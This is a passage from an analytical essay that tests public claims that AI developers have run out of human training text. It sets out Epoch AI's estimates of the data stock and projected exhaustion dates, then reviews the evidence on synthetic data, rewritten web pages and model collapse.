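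The tense of his claims changed much more than their substance. In 2023, 2024 and 2025 he said that the supply of data was finite, that pretraining would have to change form or give way to something else, and that there was still something to gain before then. In December 2024 he also said that the peak had already passed. If he meant that the stock of data had stopped growing, this is compatible with his November 2025 interview, since a supply can stop growing years before developers have got all they can from it. If he meant that developers had already used all the data, he had changed his mind by the time of that interview. On either reading, his statements are weak evidence that data had been used up.

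In 2023 Sutskever could see OpenAI's data but would not discuss it. By the time of his NeurIPS talk he had been gone from OpenAI for seven months, and in 2025 his source on Gemini was social media. This hardly affects the argument that the stock of data is finite, which anyone can check. It does weaken the claim that the peak had come by December 2024, because only the people collecting the data could have confirmed that, and he cited none of them.

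### Musk's claim that AI had used up human knowledge

Musk went much further on 8 January 2025. Mark Penn, chairman of the marketing company Stagwell, interviewed him by video for about 25 marketing executives at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. Penn first asked which technological advances would most affect people's lives in the coming decade. According to an automatic transcript on Listen Notes, Musk answered AI, which he said was advancing in hardware and software.

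He said the new development in data was synthetic data, "because we've actually run out of all the books". Developers, he said, had already turned the entire internet, every book ever written and all the interesting videos into tokens. AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge", and this had happened "basically last year", meaning 2024. He said the only way to add to it was for models to write their own material and grade it. He admitted that this was difficult, because a model may have made up the answer.

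Musk offered no other support for his claim, such as a figure, a study, or the name of a company or model that had run out of data. Penn did not ask for any and moved on to the size of Musk's data centre. Rogelberg (2025) notes in a Fortune article, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, that Musk did not respond to a request for comment. As the owner of xAI, which trains the Grok models, Musk would have known what data that company had collected, but his claim covered the whole field, and he had no obvious way of knowing what xAI's competitors had.

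Taken literally, the claim is false. Much of what people know is in company files and private letters or has never been written down, so web crawlers can't reach it. Much public text also appears to be unused. Meta trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens each, less than 4 per cent of the 400 trillion in Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate for the indexed web. Other developers may have used more, but they would have needed more than 25 times as much to reach that estimate.

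The claim is milder and easier to defend if it refers only to distinct information, as Musk's remark about cat videos suggests. Much of the text on the web is repetitive. If most of the unused text repeats what is already in the first 15 trillion tokens, a developer could have covered most of what people have publicly recorded while leaving out most of the pages. That may be partly true, but Musk did not say how anyone had measured it, and a model does not necessarily learn every fact in its training text.

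Musk's date of 2024 was also earlier than the forecasts journalists compared it with. Rogelberg cited an Epoch AI projection that companies would run out of public text between 2028 and 2032, which she called slightly more conservative. That is four to eight years later, a long gap in a field where datasets more than double every year. According to TRT World, Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, thought Musk's statement fitted a recent paper in which public data might run out by 2026, though that is still two years after Musk's date.

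Like Sutskever, Musk did not think a shortage of data would hold AI back for long. He made the strongest form of the claim that data had been used up, but within about two minutes, in the same interview, he said that AI would be able to do any cognitive task "that doesn't involve atoms" within three or four years at most.

### Earlier statements and later retellings

Altman, who is usually counted on the other side, had said something similar well before Sutskever or Musk. Rogelberg reports that Altman told the Sohn Conference Foundation in 2023 that OpenAI would run out of content to train on. He expected to be "alright" once models could write useful training data themselves. This makes it still less likely that he meant "There is no wall" to deny that human text was running short. Altman, Sutskever and Musk agreed that the supply of human text is limited, but they differed over how soon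 the limit would matter and what would replace human text.

Vinyals, who co-wrote the 2014 paper with Sutskever and by 2024 was a leader of Google's Gemini project, said that making models bigger was no longer enough because each improvement took exponentially more effort and resources, according to The Decoder. The scaling laws imply the same thing even when text is unlimited. So although The Decoder placed his remark in a story about peak data, it supports a version of the claim that returns were diminishing, not the claim that data had been used up.

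Within a day of Musk's interview, reporters were treating his claim and Sutskever's as the same. PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) credited both men with saying that AI companies had run out of real-world data, and placed their statements a few days apart when the gap was nearly four weeks. This made it seem that Sutskever, a leading researcher, had made Musk's claim, and it made Sutskever's actual claim look cruder than it was. TRT World instead understated Musk's claim, reporting that he predicted the peak "would soon be reached", although he had said the data had already run out in the previous year.

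One of the distortions came from a single word. Musk said "the cumulative sum of human knowledge", but the software behind the Listen Notes transcript transcribed "sum" as "some". The same error seems to lie behind Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2025), an English text that reads as though someone had translated it into Chinese and back. In that version, AI training has exhausted only "some accumulated human knowledge", a weaker claim that would have been true for years.

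A year later, in 2026, the Argentine news site Infobae repeated the claim as a current warning, alongside predictions Musk had made around that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. The article kept the phrase "practically last year" without dating the interview, so a reader would have concluded that human knowledge ran out in 2025.

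## How much human text is left

Musk gave no figure for the amount of text people have written. Epoch AI has been estimating it since 2022, and its central date for the end of the supply is now about four years later than it first was. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality data between 2030 and 2050. In 2024, mostly the same group put the central date at 2028. They reached that estimate by multiplying a series of numbers, several of which could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

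### From web pages to tokens

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each occurs in a large cleaned sample of web pages, and recorded how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one sample page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied by word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

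Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, supplied the amount of text on each page, about 7,000 bytes once the formatting code is gone. A token takes up about four bytes, so the raw stock is

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The group gave each factor a range of possible values and simulated the product. The published median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

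The page count is the weakest part of the estimate. Google's API reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page, and the group used the higher numbers. They also accept that Google's index could differ from the whole searchable web by a factor of two to five. As a check, they estimated how much people write. User statistics from the big platforms suggested that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The group then added up the whole history of the internet, allowing for fewer users in earlier years, and got 3,100 trillion tokens. This is an upper limit for the searchable web because it includes text behind log-ins. It makes a much larger web unlikely, but it would not reveal an index count that was three times too high.

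### How much of it is usable

Much of this text does a model no good. In one experiment that the paper relies on, models did best when the researchers kept a tenth of the raw Common Crawl text, and adding the rest helped no more than repeating the best tenth. From this and similar work, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10 and 40 per cent of web text is usable. They then allowed for training on the same text several times, which they valued at three to five times as much text. Taking the middle of both ranges (on a multiplicative scale) gives

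510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens,

which matches the paper's central figure for the "effective" stock. Epoch AI's own summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Both totals count the same pages about four times. The distinct usable text comes to about 100 trillion tokens on the paper's figures and 75 trillion on the summary's. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, which is about 4 to 5 per cent of the effective stock and 15 to 20 per cent of the distinct text.

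Training sets are an even larger share of the text that developers can download for free. Common Crawl has about 75 billion unique addresses, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 130 trillion raw tokens. If a fifth of that is usable, the archive holds about 26 trillion usable tokens, and Meta had used an amount equal to more than half of that by April 2024. People at OpenAI may have been judging by this easily available text when they told The Information that developers had extracted most of what public sources could offer, in the same year that Epoch AI projected that the supply would run out in 2028.

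The forecast changed from 2022 mostly because the group changed what it counted as usable text. In 2022, it assumed that high-quality text was about half filtered web pages and half books, papers and other curated sources, and put the stock at 10 trillion tokens, less than Llama 3 was later trained on. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Counting repeated training passes over the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

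Epoch AI has not changed the figure much since. *AI in 2030*, its September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the stock of human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The report says the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, and sooner if developers overtrain.

### When one training run would need all of it

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run on D tokens takes 6D²/20 FLOP, so a run that used an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would take

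6 × (3 × 10¹⁴)² ÷ 20 = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run that used all the text would need 54 times as much compute. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 54-fold increase would take about 2.5 years (log 54 ÷ log 5), or until the start of 2028.

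Overtraining brings the date forward, because at 100 tokens per parameter, a run of only 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need all 300 trillion tokens. That is 11 times Grok 4's compute, or about a year and a half of growth in training compute. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Epoch AI's interval.

| Effective stock | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
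| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, August 2026 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, August 2025 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, start of 2028 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, start of 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, mid-2029 | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, mid-2028 |

The projected dates for running out of text are surprisingly close together given how uncertain the stock is. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed for a compute-optimal training run more than doubles each year. Finding twice as much text would therefore delay running out by only about ten months, and finding ten times as much would delay it by less than three years.

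Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar date with a more careful method. They averaged two forecasts of dataset size, one extending the historical growth of 2.4-fold a year and the other based on how much compute developers were likely to have. Their median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock was 2028, and Epoch AI's summary gives an 80 per cent chance that it will happen between 2026 and 2032. The date moved to 2027 if models were trained with five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and to 2025 with a hundred times that ratio.

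The worked example leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that all of the compute goes into pretraining. *AI in 2030* expects some of it to shift to training for reasoning, which needs much less human text, and that would put the date back.
- It uses the rule for ordinary models. Sparse models need more text for the same compute, which would bring the date forward.
- It gives one developer access to every usable page on the web.
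- It treats a fourth reading of a page as nearly as good as the first.

The assumption about repeating text matters most. A compute-optimal training run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use all 75 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run reached that size between April and August 2026. Any larger run would have to repeat text or use other data.

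A shortage of chips is unlikely to stop developers before then. Epoch AI expects training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to be feasible by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the paper's central estimate of the effective stock. On these numbers, the claim that data is a constraint had little support in 2024 but becomes true for public text within a few years.

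### What developers had used by January 2025

Only some companies publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI keeps a table of published and estimated sizes up to August 2025, and developers' own reports give some later figures.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
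| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

When Musk spoke in January 2025, the largest training set in Epoch AI's table was Qwen2.5's, at 18 trillion tokens. That is 18 to 24 per cent of the distinct usable text on the web, if Epoch AI's central estimates are right. By the end of April, Meta and Alibaba had announced training sets of 30 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. If developers had used up human text in 2024, everything those companies added must have been repeated text, text written by models, or images. Some of it probably was, so the growth is evidence against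 Musk's claim but doesn't refute it.

Llama 3's training mixture is better evidence. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) breaks its 15.6 trillion tokens down into roughly 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text, or about 1.2 trillion multilingual tokens. More than half of the pages in Common Crawl are in languages other than English, so Meta must have left out most of the usable text in those languages.

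OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other leading companies do not publish how many tokens they used to train their leading models. Outside estimates are far below the total. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion for models of the scale of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The latest xAI model in the table is Grok-1, from November 2023, at 6.2 trillion. Even Grok 4, which came out six months after Musk's interview, would have needed only 41 trillion by the 20:1 rule.

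The exhaustion claim was probably false in January 2025, by a factor of four or five. It is much closer to the truth at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, where an effective stock of 100 trillion tokens would mean only about 26 trillion tokens of distinct text. Alibaba's 18 trillion would be 70 per cent of that. Someone with a high standard for useful text could have said in good faith that developers were close to running out, but Musk said they already had, and he included every book and all the interesting videos in his claim.

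Published training sets have stopped growing since April 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 but slightly fewer than Qwen3. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's level would have produced a set of about 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026. A shortage of good new text could explain the shortfall, but so could a shortage of compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The size of its dataset is therefore weak evidence of how much text a richer company could collect.

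Counts from different developers are also not strictly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's tokens can span several words, and that its 12.5 trillion training tokens would have been more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried. About 70 per cent of the text came from Nvidia's published Nemotron datasets, so the same text is now counted in more than one company's total. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, and 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day. OpenAI published neither figure, so both are probably estimates calculated from compute. If 150 trillion were right, OpenAI would have trained a fairly small model on more text than Epoch AI thinks the usable web contains.

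### Private text, video and new writing

Most of what people write is on closed platforms or in private messages, which Sutskever's "we have but one internet" leaves out. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens and Twitter about 17 trillion. They scaled up from four platforms, using those platforms' share of web traffic, to estimate 760 trillion tokens for closed platforms as a whole, a figure they trust only to within a factor of ten.

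Private messages are another source of text. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and the average WhatsApp message in one sample had 5.66 words. The paper estimates that this comes to 165 trillion tokens a year, but it converts words to tokens by multiplying by 0.8 when it should divide. The correct figure is about 260 trillion. Email might supply another 625 trillion a year, if one message in ten is unique. Fortune (2024) reported that a shortage of new public writing would push companies towards this private material.

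Even so, the paper estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps would delay the end of the supply by only about a year and a half. It also argued that developers probably couldn't use much of this text. Training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The writing is also likely to be worse than on the open web, and it is divided among rival companies, so Meta could train on Facebook posts but not on Gmail. Private writing easily refutes the exhaustion claim if the claim covers all text that exists, but hardly affects it under the usual definition of the data stock, which counts only text that developers can use.

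Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, objected on other grounds at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, when asked whether pretraining data was running out and whether scaling had hit a wall. According to an audience member's notes, which paraphrase him, he did not quite believe it, because Gemini had trained on only a portion of the available video. He made a related but weaker remark on the Latent Space podcast in February 2026, in the episode *Jeff Dean*. He said developers may not train on all the medical scans and laser measurements from self-driving cars that they could, because of "trade-offs" in what goes into the main pretraining mix, though he thought it useful to include a little.

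The podcast remark suggests a reason for caution about the unused video. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to leave out some text for every hour of video it adds. Google may have left video out because text improved Gemini more for the same amount of compute. In that case the company does have spare data, but it is less useful than the data already used. Google also owns YouTube, so its access to video is weak evidence of what other developers can get.

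Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of video from the 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, about a trillion seconds a year, and count each second as 30 tokens of text. Over ten years that comes to nearly 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion, which must be an error or reflect a different assumption. YouTube has about 7 per cent of internet traffic, so the same method gives about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video, compared with the paper's 1,350 trillion. The higher figure is ten times the effective stock of text, and *AI in 2030* also says that images, audio and video might multiply the public stock by ten or more.

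But the figure of 30 tokens a second is a guess. If only the speech in a video is useful, each second contains at most four or five useful tokens, and ten years of YouTube contain about 40 trillion. *AI in 2030* adds that training on such data would have to improve valuable abilities as much as training on text does, and that models were still worse at answering questions about pictures than about text. Dean's objection is therefore strong against Musk's claim that all the interesting videos had gone into training, but weaker against the narrower claim that good text is running short.

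New writing helps least. The paper estimates that web text grows by between nothing and 10 per cent a year, and even 10 per cent would delay the date in the worked example by less than four months. Google's index doesn't appear to have grown over the past decade, which the paper describes as surprising because people publish new pages every day. It suggests that dead links might cancel out the new pages (between 2 and 16 per cent of links break each year), that Google might be capping the size of its index, or that both Google and Common Crawl might be missing growth outside the West. If dead links are the explanation, Sutskever's claim that the stock of data is fixed is closer to being literally true than it seems.

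Companies could also pay people to write. By the paper's arithmetic, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The wages would roughly equal what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the result would be less text than Common Crawl already has.

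### What the estimates do not subtract

Villalobos and colleagues counted every page in Google's index, without deducting those whose owners forbid AI companies to train on them. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that publishers are adding such bans. If bans removed half of the usable text, the date in the worked example would be about ten months earlier. The actual effect might be larger, because newspapers and scientific publishers have more to protect than the owners of neglected websites, and filters would have kept more of their text.

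Pages written by AI also distort the count. The paper excluded machine-written text from its estimate of how much people write, but a count of indexed pages includes it. The more machine-written pages there are, the more an estimate based on Google's index overstates the supply of human text. According to the notes from NeurIPS, Dean said that text from weaker models had spread across the web and could make a new model worse, and that his team had spent a great deal of time on filtering. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a model's output, were only a partial answer because many models do not add them. The fixed supply of pages from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 needs much less checking.

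The supply also differs greatly between languages. Stan cites the internet tracker W3Techs, which puts Chinese at 1.3 per cent of web content, against nearly half for English, 6 per cent for Spanish and 5 per cent for Japanese. If that share held across 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, only 1.3 trillion would be in Chinese. The true amount could be several times higher, because survey results on the languages of the web vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues cite figures for English from 20 to 59 per cent. But much Chinese writing is on apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

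The published training sets suggest that this is a narrower limit on Chinese AI than Stan claims in comparing it to the American restrictions on chip exports. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both Chinese, reported training on 36 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, more than Meta reported for Llama 4. On these estimates, most of that cannot have been Chinese web text. Developers in China can also train on English pages, but they can't get from them the knowledge that people have written down only in Chinese.

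## Whether text written by models can replace human text

The estimates of the remaining text leave out whatever models might write, and Altman, Musk and Amodei were all counting on exactly that.

### The remedy as its supporters described it

Amodei gave the fullest argument in November 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He compared scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients (network size, training time and data) that stops if one runs out. He thought the internet might hold hundreds of trillions of words, but that much of this text was repetitive or written to rank well in search results. He still said he would bet against data becoming the limit.

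He described two remedies. The first was for a model to generate more text like the text its developer already had, or even to generate text from scratch. As an example, he cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without human games, by playing against itself, and surpassed human level. The second was to combine reinforcement learning with the intermediate steps that reasoning models such as o1 write out, which he called another kind of synthetic data. He guessed that one of these methods would overcome the limit and said that Anthropic was working on synthetic data, but he gave no results.

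Two months later, Musk described a simpler version, in which a model would "write an essay or come up with a thesis" and then grade itself (Nairametrics, 2025). He wondered how anyone would know if the model had "hallucinated the answer or it's a real answer", where hallucinating means producing something fluent but false. This second quote is from the Guardian's report, reproduced in a post by Currier (2025), *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training ‘exhausted’*.

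Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *#475* (2025), released on 23 July, that he was not very worried about running out of good human data. Developers now had enough real data to build systems that could generate more, he said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, but the generated data had to come "from the right distribution", meaning that it had the same variety as real data, in the same proportions. In Google DeepMind: The Podcast's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025), released on 16 December, he said that models could generate their own data, especially in coding and mathematics, "where you can verify the answer", and that the supply was in some sense unlimited.

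### What a model can add to its own training text

A model cannot know anything about the world that neither its training data nor its prompts gave it. Information theory makes the objection exact. Let W be the state of the world, D the training data, P the prompts and Y whatever the model writes. If D and P are the model's only contact with the world, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D, P),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. A developer can generate a thousand trillion tokens without raising the right-hand side at all, and the left-hand side can easily be much smaller, because a model forgets or garbles some of what was in its data.

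Supporters of synthetic data have two good replies. The first is that a developer can add information from outside the model by testing what the model writes and keeping only what passes. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. Finding out which attempt succeeded supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the answer. That is far less information than a book contains, but the model didn't have it before.

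The other reply is that the inequality applies to what an ideal reader could get out of the data, and training gets out much less. A model may learn more from a clear rewrite of a muddled page, even though the rewrite adds no information. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on "epiplexity", a measure of the structure in data that a learner can pick up. One observation from that work is that when a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, learning to reverse it can teach a model more than learning to compute it.

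Checks on model-written text differ in the information they add. A proof checker gives an ideal reasoner nothing new, because a theorem already follows from its axioms, but it helps a real model a great deal. A laboratory measurement gives even an ideal reasoner new information. A simulator adds what its developers believed about the world, including their mistakes.

### One answer that is cheap to check and one that is not

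Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes minutes, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If a model solves such problems one time in twenty, a developer can ask for 100 attempts, check each answer by multiplying, and keep the five or so correct solutions for training. The resulting training text is far more accurate than what the model usually writes. A program can also generate the problems by multiplying pairs of primes.

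The supply of model-written data with checkable answers is unlimited, as Hassabis said, but it covers a narrow range of subjects. A billion factorised numbers, for example, contain no information about history. A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and multiplying the factors checks only the answer.

Now suppose a model is asked how many people died of plague in a certain market town in 1349. Its training text contains one chronicle that gives 700 and several later books that copied it. Of the model's 100 answers, 80 are 700 and the rest vary. A second copy of the model, used as the grader, also rates 700 highest because it was trained on the same text. If the chronicler exaggerated, grading makes his error more common in the next training set than in the last. Reading a burial roll in an archive would add new information and might settle the matter, but a historian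 who spent an hour on each claim would need about 500 working years to check a million claims.

Grading of this kind can still catch contradictions. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample of machine-written text in which an 18th-century church "dates from the late 19th century". A grader that knew nothing about the church could reject that date, but not a wrong date that fit the rest of the text. Musk's examples, an essay and a thesis, are much closer to the plague question than to the factors of 8,051.

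### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues ran the experiment that made the term "model collapse" famous. They used it for a decline over generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output has little variety left.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data," a 2024 paper in Nature, describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. The researchers trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles, and trained the next generation on the results. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text,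 perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points, on the most likely reading of the paper. When each generation's training data included a random tenth of the original text, the damage was minor.

Rare material disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and each generation of a model trains on 1,000 sentences sampled from the previous one. The chance that a sample misses the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and a lost fact cannot come back. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the sampling is repeated indefinitely, with no other source of error, the chance of losing such a fact is 99.9 per cent.

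But the experiment applies to a developer who discards the human text after using it once, which no company has a reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared that practice with keeping all the text. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new training set of the same size. In one series, the new set replaced the previous one, and in the other it was added to all the earlier sets. The table gives the loss.

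| Model | First generation | Fourth, stories added | Fourth, stories replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The models with added stories also had more text to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran another series in which synthetic text replaced the original stories but the total amount of text grew at the same rate. The smallest model still got worse, reaching 2.18, so keeping the original stories, rather than having more text, prevented collapse.

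Whether the added stories did much good is less clear. In a run with only a fifth of the original set, the first generation had a loss of 2.56, and adding three generations of synthetic stories brought it down to 2.28. Simply going over the original fifth three times brought it down to 1.99, with less computing. (The "original" stories were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. They are a forgiving test, being simple and much alike.)

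Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the comparison mathematically for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy examples. Write c for the first generation's error. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is nc. If the datasets accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

because the nth dataset makes up only one nth of the total, and its effect on the squared error is the square of that. After ten generations, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation, and however long accumulation continues it never reaches 1.65c. That rules out collapse, but it also means that no later generation does better than the first. In this simple setting, synthetic data is something a model can survive rather than something it benefits from.

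*Strong Model Collapse*, published later in 2024, appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It concludes that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models generally suffer more if the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data. The disagreement is mostly about what to compare. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total number of examples fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and it counts a lasting disadvantage against real data as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept every real example and counted only errors that grow without limit. *Position* (2025) explains how much these definitions matter. When synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data, the real share also falls towards zero, yet the error in the linear case stays bounded.

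A developer who has run out of human text adds model-written text to it rather than replacing it, so the studies of accumulation are the better guide. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation can prevent collapse if the models meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some models collapse badly even with accumulation.

### Rewritten web pages in pretraining

Developers have models rewrite existing web pages more often than they let models train on their own unguided output. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, for example, contains roughly two trillion tokens of rewritten web text, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026).

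Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest test of training on model-written text. It covered over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, either by rewriting web pages or by composing new "textbooks" around words and outlines taken from the web. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse.

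If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a fivefold to tenfold saving would postpone the end of the text supply by two to three years. But the comparison was with unfiltered web text, most of which a good filter would have removed, so some of the saving probably came from cleaning up bad pages. A developer who already filters carefully would probably save less.

The best share of synthetic text settled at around 30 per cent for rewritten pages and lower for textbooks. As the amount of training data grew, a mixture with two-thirds rewritten text did marginally better than one with one-third, but as the models grew, it did marginally worse. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. Their largest model was less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and they say the trend needs checking at frontier scale.

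*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports gains that do not shrink steadily as models grow. Models trained on its rewritten text beat models trained on Nvidia's by 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. Both datasets were synthetic, so the result shows that better rewriting still helps at 8 billion parameters, but it does not measure how much either dataset would help a company short of human text.

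Niklaus and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with filtered web text as the baseline. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. A model trained only on FineWeb-HQ, a filtered collection of web pages, scored 11.82, and one trained on DCLM, the best web dataset in the comparison, scored 13.77. The other models were trained on half ordinary and half rewritten pages, both from FineWeb-HQ. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.14 and condensing them gave 13.17, which beat the source pages alone but not DCLM. Turning pages into mathematical word problems gave 15.31, tables 14.83, lists of questions and answers 14.45, and tutorials 14.30, all better than DCLM. The tests included school mathematics and questions about tables, which may have favored those formats.

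They also varied the model that did the rewriting. One with 1 billion parameters produced better training text (15.31) than one with 27 billion (14.76), and Kang and colleagues likewise found no benefit in going from 8 billion to 70 billion. These results bear on the information-theoretic objection, because if the improvement came mainly from knowledge the rewriting model had gained in its own training, larger models should have produced better text. The evidence instead suggests that the improvement came from the form of the text. That is encouraging for a company at the frontier, which has no better-informed model to learn from.

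Kim and colleagues came closest to testing a real data wall. They tried to train the best 300-million-parameter model they could from only 200 million tokens of web text, in 164,000 documents, with no limit on computing. An outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote every document up to 32 times. Loss on unseen web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then seemed to level off. Reaching the same loss with human text alone would have taken an estimated 1.48 times as much of it.

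At an average of 708 tokens each, the rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, but they were only as useful as some 96 million tokens of new human text, or one token for every 39. Joining all the versions of a document into one very long "megadoc" raised the multiplier from 1.48 to 1.64. Splitting the document into pieces and inserting a model-written explanation at each break raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off. If multipliers of 1.48 and 1.80 held for a frontier model, they would delay the end of the text supply by about six months and nine months, respectively.

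Even that may overstate the gain, because Llama 3.1 had learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, 78,000 times the experiment's limit of 200 million. Kim and colleagues used it because a model trained on that few tokens cannot follow instructions. Based on further tests, they argue that what Llama had already learned does not explain all of the gain, and they expect the method to work when a sufficiently large model rewrites its own training text.

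Evidence from inside the leading companies is much thinner. An anonymous OpenAI employee told The Information in November 2024 that part of Orion's training text came from GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models, and that Orion might resemble those older models in some respects. The worry is plausible, since a model trained on another's output will pick up some of its habits and errors, but OpenAI has published no measurement of the effect. Some resemblance to older models would not by itself explain why Orion improved less than OpenAI had hoped.

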